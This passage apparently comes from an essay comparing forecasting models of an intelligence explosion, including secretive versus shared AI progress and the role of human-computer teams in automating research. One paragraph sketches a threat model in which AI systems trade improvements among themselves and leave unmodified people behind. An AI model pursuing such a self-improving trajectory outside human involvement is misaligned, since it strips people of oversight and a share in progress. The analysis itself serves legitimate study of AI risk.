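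Yudkowsky describes two extremes for AI. In one, a few secretive projects build systems so different that they can't use each other's improvements. A seven-day lead could then grow until nobody could catch up. In the other, AI systems are similar enough to trade improvements, and each gets most of its progress from the rest of the world. He leaned towards the first, mainly because he expected very large returns. But he thought the second was possible, partly because chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared the code.

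Today's situation has features of both. Leading AI companies train similar kinds of models, so they could use many of each other's ideas, but they keep their best methods secret. Christiano expected companies to share the improvements AI makes, just as they share ordinary research. If Reed is right, even a company that shares nothing depends on the economy for problems its models can learn from.

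People would not necessarily remain part of a feedback loop that runs through the economy. AI systems could trade new algorithms that people can't install in their brains. Yudkowsky therefore expected even a worldwide intelligence explosion to leave unmodified people behind, unless some of the AI systems had the specific goal of helping them.

### Putting the human-computer unit into the models

Only Cotra and Christiano describe humans and computers working together from beginning to end. Bostrom counts people as part of optimization power, but adding their effort to the AI's can hide a task that only people can do. Yudkowsky allows for a period when progress still depends on people. Eth and Davidson begin after people have left the process, because they want to know what software could do by itself.

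Chalmers counts a person whose thinking extends into technology as partly artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent human-computer unit could be the greater-than-human intelligence that starts his argument. He concentrates on machines because he expects the biological part to limit speed, and thinks such a unit would be at best the first stage of an explosion. The human part does improve, but slowly. In their 2012 exchange, Hanson pointed out that IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and Chalmers replied that this would add only 90 points in 300 years.

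The start of full automation matters less if a model includes people and AI working together. Suppose that AI doing all the research would make progress 30 times as fast as people working alone. If people and AI together are already ten times as fast as people alone, handing over the last human tasks only triples the pace. People and AI will also have found many of the easier improvements by then, so fully automated research would start on harder problems than if people had worked without AI.

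The date also becomes harder to predict. A model that starts with full automation can't say how long the last human tasks will last.

A model that includes humans and computers working as a unit lets us make predictions we can check now, such as how much each new generation of AI should speed up the people who use it. Eth and Davidson's model does not explain the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, where people were still doing much of the research, though they could be right about what follows full automation.
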